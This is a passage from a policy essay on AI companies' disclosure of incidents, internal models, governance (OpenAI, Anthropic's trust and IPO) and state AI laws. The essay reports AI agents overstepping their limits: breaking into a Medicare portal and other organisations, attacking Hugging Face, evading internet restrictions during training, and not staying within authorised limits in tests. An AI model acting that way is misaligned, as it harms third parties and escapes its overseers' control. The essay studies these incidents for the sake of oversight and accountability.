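| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face knew by 16 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; detailed reports on 26 August |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | – | 30 July |
| Google's breach | May | – | – | Confirmed in September |

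The Medicare case has the fullest record, because a senator's request led the Australian government to release almost 100 pages of emails and messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from them. OpenAI had asked an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The model broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site.

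Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual figure for the delay, but it counts the breach by its American date and the email by its Australian date. By either country's calendar, the gap was 83 days. OpenAI was unaware of what its agent had done for at most 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 before telling the agency. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, and writing sooner could have shortened the second, although OpenAI may have spent part of that time checking what had happened.

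The Australian government was slow too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that its systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency took the website offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. On 18 September, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without "mutual agreement", which suggests that a victim may also want to delay bad news.

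On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six other incidents and published a new policy for reporting incidents. According to Tom's Hardware, the policy puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", which would explain why the Medicare breach was missing. Such a delay can protect a victim that hasn't yet fixed the vulnerability. But by then the agency had known about the breach for several days and had taken the site offline, so this reason for delay was weaker.

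Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, so it could not have warned anyone before then. METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, which is listed in its *Featured Research*.

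Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's breaches happened during tests the company had set up incorrectly. The earliest was in April, so up to about four months passed before the public heard. Without the date when Anthropic's staff first noticed, it isn't clear how much of this delay was concealment. The same is true of the four months between Google's breach and its confirmation.

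If a law sets a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, it should also require the company to search its records for incidents. Similarly, a law that requires companies to publish test results should also require them to test.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

Outsiders could not have tested the agent that entered the Medicare website. Companies train models and use them internally for months before releasing them, and some are never released.

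The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models in approximately July, August to September, and September to October 2026. All three were still unreleased when METR described them on 5 November, so the oldest had existed for at least three months. This is a minimum for one model and doesn't establish a typical lag. METR also found an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022.

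When a company's models improve faster, the same delay in disclosure leaves more progress undisclosed. If the rate of improvement doubles, a four-month delay leaves as much progress undisclosed as an eight-month delay did before.

Outsiders who look only at released models may misjudge the pace of AI progress. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated its recent progress at about 1.7 times the earlier rate, and that including internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. The difference is well within the margin of error, and 1.7 is already a large increase, so the policy researcher Peter Wildeford goes too far in concluding that only people who count the internal models can see the acceleration. Including those models does make it harder to dismiss the speed-up as a single jump from one model.

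A few outsiders have been allowed to examine AI companies' internal models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test theirs and read the models' chains of reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided what non-public evidence METR could publish.

### Employees who speak out

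Employees often learn about new models and accidents long before outsiders do. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the terms and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

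The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
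- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- allow current and former staff to discuss risks publicly, while protecting trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the most contentious, because the employee would decide when the other channels have failed and what is safe to reveal. An independent organisation could receive the same information without making it public, but would need enough expertise to judge it.

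In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace and for independent evaluators inside AI companies. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* describes the essay as a response.

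NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares vested. Giving up money makes it more likely that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the risk. His public warning was mainly a judgement, so outsiders couldn't check it as they could check a test result. Colleagues who stayed have shares to lose, so their silence is weak evidence that they disagree with him.

### Government testers

A government can employ its own experts to test models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023. The following year it worked with its American counterpart to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institutes published their results but noted that they had limited time for the tests. They also depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

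Testers can use only the information they receive. Australia launched an AI Safety Institute in early 2026, but nobody involved it in the Medicare case at first. On 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email, a member of the minister's staff asked whether the agency had contacted the institute, and it had not. The institute learned of the case that day, after the agency had taken the website offline.

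### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside look at a frontier company so far, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work on improving its models. If the effect is large, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than people outside the company expect.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the main evidence:

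- **Test scores.** METR used an Anthropic index that combines results from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- **Computing power.** METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration.
- **Staff.** In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence.

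METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was also very uncertain about that estimate.

Even if employees were right about the factor of 12, it would be compatible with a doubling for the whole company. Suppose AI makes half the work on a new model 12 times as fast and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its former time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

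The estimate also depends on the earlier period being typical. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. But if 10 was unusually low and 13 would have been normal, the ratio is about 1.5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got a ratio of 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and between 1.1 and 2.9 when it varied its methods. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

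Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals. Readers know that evidence is missing but must largely trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR's own staff disagreed about what it meant.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models and depends on the companies for access. Its record gives some reassurance about its independence. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR access in August.

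METR could see what Anthropic had left out of its public August risk report because it had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close to 2 that guess was and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

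The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic was about to list its shares, so concern about the share price could explain its redactions, but so could competition with other developers or concern about safety. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The missing evidence is therefore not a clear sign of short-termism. The publication of METR's headline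 figure also does not show that Anthropic put openness before its listing, because investors may welcome faster progress.

McCandlish also said that METR's assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised. An evaluator who stays inside a company can notice changes that one visiting for 11 weeks would miss. But the public will learn little more if the company can still remove the most important evidence, so the evaluator's right to publish matters as much as their access.

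### What Exxon's records revealed

People who suspect AI companies of hiding what they know often compare them to the oil company Exxon. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that the company's scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed and with the company's public statements.

Between 63% and 83% of Exxon's warming forecasts were accurate, depending on the measure. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, and they were at least as good as those by independent scientists. The company's scientists also predicted fairly well when human-caused warming would become detectable. In public, however, Exxon stressed the uncertainty of climate science and cast doubt on climate models. Journalists brought many of the internal documents to wide attention in 2015, nearly four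 decades after the earliest were written.

A company can therefore foresee a harm decades ahead and still act as if it were unlikely. Most of the damage from warming falls on people other than Exxon's owners, which explains the company's conduct more simply than a short time horizon does. Ignorance explains it poorly, although accurate forecasts by Exxon's scientists don't prove that executives believed them. ExxonMobil has denied misleading the public, and its scientists published some of the same research in academic journals.

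The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Exxon's scientists used well-understood physics to forecast a single quantity, whereas AI companies often don't know what their next model will be able to do. Researchers could check Exxon's forecasts against decades of temperature records, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. Exxon also played down the danger in public, while Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its stock-market filing to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times. Some critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful.

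In one respect, outsiders are worse off with AI than they were with climate change, because they can't study a model that only an AI company's staff can use. Independent scientists could study the climate without Exxon's help and reached conclusions similar to the company's, so governments didn't need its records to know about global warming.

### The case for secrecy

AI companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of a security flaw can help criminals exploit it before anyone fixes it. Test results that show how a model assists with biological weapons could help someone build them. A description of what speeds up research might help rivals, including hostile states, go faster. A company that expects to give away its discoveries, including those about safety, may also invest less in making them.

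METR has accepted some of these arguments. In October 2025, it judged that Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report were "justified on balance". A reader commenting on Transformer's article raised a related objection, that calls for transparency seldom explain how companies can share test results without leaking sensitive information.

Part of the answer is to give different people different information. A company can give a regulator a dangerous test result in confidence, and tell the public only that the model failed the test and what the company did about it. It can tell the victim of a break-in immediately, and everyone else after the victim has fixed the vulnerability. OpenAI had no obvious security reason to wait 29 days before telling Services Australia, since only the agency could repair the website.

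Companies also sometimes withhold information that the trade-secret argument doesn't cover. Knowing the date of a breach, the share of computing power spent on safety, or whether an outside tester had seen a model before release would do little to help a rival build a better model. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, so it may have less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Anthropic.

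When a company discloses information confidentially, the public has to rely on whoever receives it. Companies could reduce this problem by letting a second group of experts examine the redacted evidence and by setting a date for making it public. A method for speeding up research that would help rivals in November 2026 may be common knowledge two years later. Publishing it then would do the company little harm and would let outsiders check whether METR had been right.

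## Decisions inside AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Lawsuits, public quarrels and stock-market filings sometimes show outsiders how an AI company made a decision. These cases aren't a fair sample, since a company that quietly skips a safety test, or takes an extra month over one, usually leaves no public record. But in a well-documented case, outsiders can compare who had the right to decide with who got their way, and ask whether a deadline affected the result.

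### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision; the other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the board had unusually strong formal authority because it belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business and had no legal duty to increase shareholders' profit.

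Altman returned five days later. TIME attributes this to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but the staff and Microsoft had more power in practice because the directors couldn't run an AI company without its researchers. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman then left.

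Employees had a short-term financial reason to sign the letter calling for Altman's return, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. But an employee who planned to keep the shares for 20 years also had good reason to sign, since the company seemed likely to collapse otherwise. Many employees also trusted Altman, and the board gave them no evidence against him that they could check.

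The dispute may not have been about long-term safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If he did, the board couldn't have judged the risks properly even with its power intact. The case shows how weak formal authority can be, but it is poor evidence of short time horizons.

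### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised anything above the cap to the non-profit. In December 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the plan in court, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. It completed the conversion that October, removing the cap on returns. The non-profit received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

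The non-profit's board had the formal authority to approve OpenAI's restructuring, but investors could use a deadline to press it. The Japanese company SoftBank could cut its planned investment from up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

The deadline was near, but investors who wanted to remove the cap were thinking about profits that might be many years away. A cap of 100 times the investment costs an investor nothing until the investment has grown a hundredfold. Removing the cap moved the largest possible gains from a charity to shareholders, which patient shareholders would want even more than impatient ones. Decision-makers' disregard for effects on other people therefore explains the change better than short-termism does.

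Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later left, sued over its move away from non-profit status. Court records from the case reveal some of the founders' motives in 2017, when they first discussed a for-profit company. In private notes from that year, co-founder Greg Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also worried that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the non-profit if they converted it a few months later. But other records show that the founders expected to need billions of dollars to compete with Google, and that Musk wanted control of the for-profit company himself. OpenAI has accused Musk of quoting the notes selectively.

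The notes are good evidence that money mattered to Brockman in 2017, but weaker evidence about the 2025 decision, which a different board made and which had to satisfy state officials.

### Anthropic changes its pause pledge

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. The company's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board dropped the unconditional promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

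A race explains this change better than a short time horizon does, because the new policy makes a pause depend on the company's lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader in a race also has more reason to slow down alone.

Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round 12 days earlier, so the timing doesn't suggest that it was trying to please investors before a round. In the same month, it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government responded by designating it a "supply chain risk to national security", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* A company that cared only about its next few quarters would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

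Anthropic could still use its rivals as an excuse. Outsiders can't easily check the new condition, because companies keep their unreleased models secret and Anthropic can decide for itself what counts as a significant lead. If two companies with similar models both adopted this policy, each could cite the other as its reason to continue.

Less than two months later, in April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos after internal tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust had helped them delay Mythos, but that they had "felt they were leading the pack" at the time. So this case also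 fits the race explanation. It shows that Anthropic will give up some sales to protect other people's computers, but not that it would do so if a rival were about to overtake it.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, although no law required it. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

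OpenAI's next pause was wider. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It gave no end date and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

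Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier training environments. Training environments are simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error.

The companies haven't published what these decisions cost them, but a rough upper estimate is possible for OpenAI. Its revenue was running at just over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, according to Sherwood News, and at more than $40 billion by mid-August 2026, according to The Business Times. The yearly rate was therefore rising by about $30 billion a year. If a pause sets back all of that growth by two weeks, revenue over the following year falls by about

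$30 billion × 2/52 = $1.2 billion

That is about 3% of annual revenue at the August rate, and less than 0.1% of the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September. The true cost was probably lower, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models and paused only part of its training in August.

| Decision | What prompted it | Had outsiders exposed the problem first? | Rough cost |
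|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Yes, Hugging Face had announced the attack a month earlier | Up to $1.2 billion |
| OpenAI's pause in September | An agent that evaded internet restrictions during training | Not this incident, but older ones became public that week | Up to $0.6 billion for each week |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | No outside exposure of this fault is known | Up to $7.5 billion if the next model comes three months later |
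| Anthropic's pause in August | Its models' breaches of three organisations | Anthropic announced the breaches itself, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement | Probably small, as it kept training models |

Publicity probably contributed to most of these decisions. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to the summer's break-ins, not to the incident on 20 September. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company will act on information that only it has. OpenAI's planned listing should have made the company eager to show progress, but OpenAI interrupted training and delayed the listing.

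But these pauses don't show whether companies neglect distant harm. The models were already breaking into other organisations' computers, and another accident could have brought lawsuits or new restrictions within months, so even an executive looking only two years ahead would have had reason to pause. The pauses were also limited. Anthropic kept training new models, and thezvi expects OpenAI to release version 6.2 of Astra, so the shelving looks more like a delay than a decision to stop.

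### The calls for pacing

The AI company employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* have almost no formal authority over the pace of AI development. In 2023 OpenAI's staff changed a decision within days because most of them threatened to leave together. Leaders can learn their staff's opinions from a letter without such a threat, but they still make the decision themselves.

In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on how fast to develop AI, and cooperation between countries. ANI reported that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and that Altman promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

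Evaluators could make coordination easier, but they don't slow development by themselves. At a conference, Altman described the current situation as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said more caution was warranted, according to NPR.

In an interview on the day Anthropic listed, Amodei explained what pacing means at the company. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said AI had made it possible to go from 60 miles an hour to 200, and that Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and spend the rest of the gain on building its models "in the right way". That would still be one and a half times as fast as before. METR's estimate for October was about twice as fast. Whether 90 is slow enough depends on how fast safety research is moving, which Amodei's comparison leaves out.

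### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 is the most important test so far of whether an AI company can take investors' money without giving them control. The company sold shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50, according to the Hindustan Times. By the end of the day Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares. Class A and Class N give holders a financial stake in the company, while the other three carry only votes.

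| Class | Held by | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and employees | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general shareholder matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of certain directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

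Each of Anthropic's seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. This control ends about three years after the number of founders still at the company falls below three. The arrangement protects the founders from impatient shareholders, but it also prevents shareholders from removing them for being reckless.

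The trust is supposed to prevent that. It has five trustees, who choose their own successors and have no financial stake in Anthropic. The lawyers who designed it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it grew out of the founders' commitment to social good and their belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. The trust can only choose directors. It can't give orders to the company's managers or dismiss its chief executive, though the directors can dismiss him.

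### The seventh seat

Press accounts differ on how many of the seven directors the trust controls. NPR reports that it can appoint four. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article, gives the number as three. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders have a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

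On paper, four board seats belong to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company's prospectus gives the trust's directors a majority. But the trust can fill only three of those seats freely, because the founders can block its choice for the fourth. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose nominees, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

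Suppose the trust wants to delay a dangerous model and the founders don't. The trust can replace its three directors with people who will vote for a delay, and the founders can replace theirs with people who will vote against it. The seventh director then decides. If that director sides with the founders, the trust can't replace that director without the founders' consent.

The trust already lacked a board majority before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei entitled to break most ties. The seat was still empty in early October, after Anthropic disclosed over the summer that its models had broken into three organisations. The trust had the right to fill the seat, so the founders' power alone may not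 explain the vacancy.

### How the founders could remove the trust

Founders who lost a vote could also try to abolish the trust. NPR reports that this would take the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. An earlier article, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had warned that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust on terms that Anthropic hadn't published. The prospectus confirms that shareholders can help to do this, but any one founder could block it, so outside investors can't do it by themselves.

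Employees could help the founders win such a vote. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if the founders and the trust disagreed over delaying a powerful model, the founders and employees could "basically ally" and neutralise the trust. thezvi also concludes that the two groups can overrule it together.

Employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though holdings vary widely. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. If a safety delay lowered the share price by 5%, each founder would lose at least $1 billion on paper and the average employee about $2.2 million, while the trustees would lose nothing.

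Charitable pledges reduce the share of these losses that people bear themselves. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so a founder who kept this voluntary pledge would bear only $200 million of that $1 billion. According to thezvi, employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which gives more say to people willing to give money away. But these employees may still oppose a delay, because a lower share price also leaves less for the charity.

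### Anthropic's defence and the doubts about it

Anthropic argues that the trustees' lack of a financial stake leaves them free to judge whether the company is balancing profit and safety properly. It also says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and said it would not bend to business or political pressure.

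The company also warns investors in its prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to postpone or abandon opportunities, even if this hurts shareholders in the near term, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this kind of commitment might lead some investors to discount the shares. Strong first-day demand doesn't show whether they did, because nobody knows what the shares would have cost without the commitment.

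Gadinis uses Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter to show what a public benefit corporation can do. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so the directors' duty to shareholders obliged them to sell, even if they thought he would be a bad owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken the public's interests into account. But under Delaware law, people whom an AI system might harm cannot sue directors for striking the wrong balance unless they own enough shares in the company.

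Other doubts concern the people who would use these powers. Gadinis notes that the trust can't make the directors' everyday decisions. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may be good at managing risk in general, but they would have to rely heavily on Anthropic's researchers to judge a new model.

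Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit is costly. She also worries that people who sincerely believe they are helping humanity may not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. A trust whose members share the founders' beliefs would not correct that mistake.

After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the design of its trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). Rules that protect a company from a sudden revolt by its directors also make it harder for those directors to stop a reckless chief executive.

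Anthropic could afford to delay a model for several months, so a shortage of money would be a poor excuse for rushing one. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It then received roughly $79 billion from its listing and $26 billion from a private sale of shares, for a total of about $237 billion. Estimates of its commitments, mostly for computing power, range from about $500 billion for the contracts it can't cancel to $900.9 billion for everything. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic could meet them for between two and a half and five years without any revenue, leaving aside its other costs. Over a longer period, though, it needs rapid growth to pay for what it has ordered.

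The first day of trading is weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave. A better test would come if a profitable model produced a dangerous result shortly before one of the dates in 2027 when insiders may sell large numbers of shares. If the company delayed the model then, with a rival close behind, its protections would deserve more trust.

### The objection that AI investors are patient

Many people in finance would dispute that AI companies face short-term pressure at all. Hoffman (2026) makes this case in *AI executives are thinking in centuries*. At the time, Google's parent company, Alphabet, was selling a 100-year bond and had just spent only 16% of its quarterly profit on share buybacks, the lowest proportion in eight years. Technology companies are putting shareholders' money into AI projects that will take years to pay off, if they ever do. Investors have also funded years of losses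 at OpenAI and paid a very high multiple of Anthropic's current earnings.

This is a strong objection to the idea that investors think only about the next quarter, but it is less clear that they are willing to wait when waiting hurts. Hoffman notes that technology executives have so far been able to make very long-term bets and still get rich immediately, because share prices rose with each new plan. She thinks this is starting to change, and cites the software company Oracle as an example.

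An investor who expects to sell shares next month can also pay for a distant profit, because they only need to believe that the next buyer will value it. Investors therefore still react to short-term news. When Anthropic reported that its revenue had grown by 45% in three months, thezvi called this "not good growth" and noted that the company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. A manager who wants to please such investors has reason to release the next model on time, even though the profit is years away.

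A company can be patient about profit without caring about other people. Suppose an AI project costs a company $50 million today. In ten years it will bring the company $200 million and do $300 million of harm. The company will have to pay for 1% of that harm, or $3 million, so it expects to gain $197 million in year ten.

| Discount rate | Value today of the company's gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|
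| 15% | $49 million | Reject the project |
| 5% | $121 million | Go ahead |

The impatient company turns the project down because the profit is too far away, while the patient company goes ahead even though the harm is larger than the profit. In this case, lengthening the company's time horizon makes the outcome worse for everyone else. Making the company pay for all the harm would stop the project at either discount rate.

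Share prices are especially uninformative about the worst outcomes. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if its AI killed everyone. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that possibility, however far ahead they look. The same applies to choosing between Anthropic's shares and any other investment, so a high share price isn't evidence that investors think extinction is unlikely.

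## Decisions by governments, 2023 to 2026

A government can make AI companies pay for harm to other people, which shareholders have little reason to do. But it has to understand what it is regulating, and it has mostly had to ask the companies for that information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, under a 1950 law, the Defense Production Act, that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Since then, most binding American rules for frontier models have come from the states.

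### California, New York and Illinois

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic won some amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This objection suggests honest doubt about the bill, but he also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which suggests that he feared losing the industry.

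In the same month Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of the subject. In the resulting report, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm and took no position on any bill. They mainly recommended ways to obtain more information, including a system for reporting accidents. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which takes this approach. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to:

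- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks;
- publish a safety report with each new frontier model;
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare website might not have counted as a critical incident under the law, because nobody was hurt. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 13 minutes of revenue for OpenAI at its August 2026 rate. The law therefore does little to make companies pay for harm, and its effect depends mostly on what people do with the information.

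New York's RAISE Act requires similar safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that weakened it. The legislature's version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, which Hochul negotiated down to $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

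Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law by requiring independent audits. Without an audit, a company can comply by publishing a report that outsiders cannot check.

OpenAI now supports part of what it opposed in 2024. In October 2026 it wrote to Newsom in favour of requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It may have changed its position because of the summer's break-ins, or because it expected strict rules anyway and wanted to influence them. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair.

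### Europe postpones its rules

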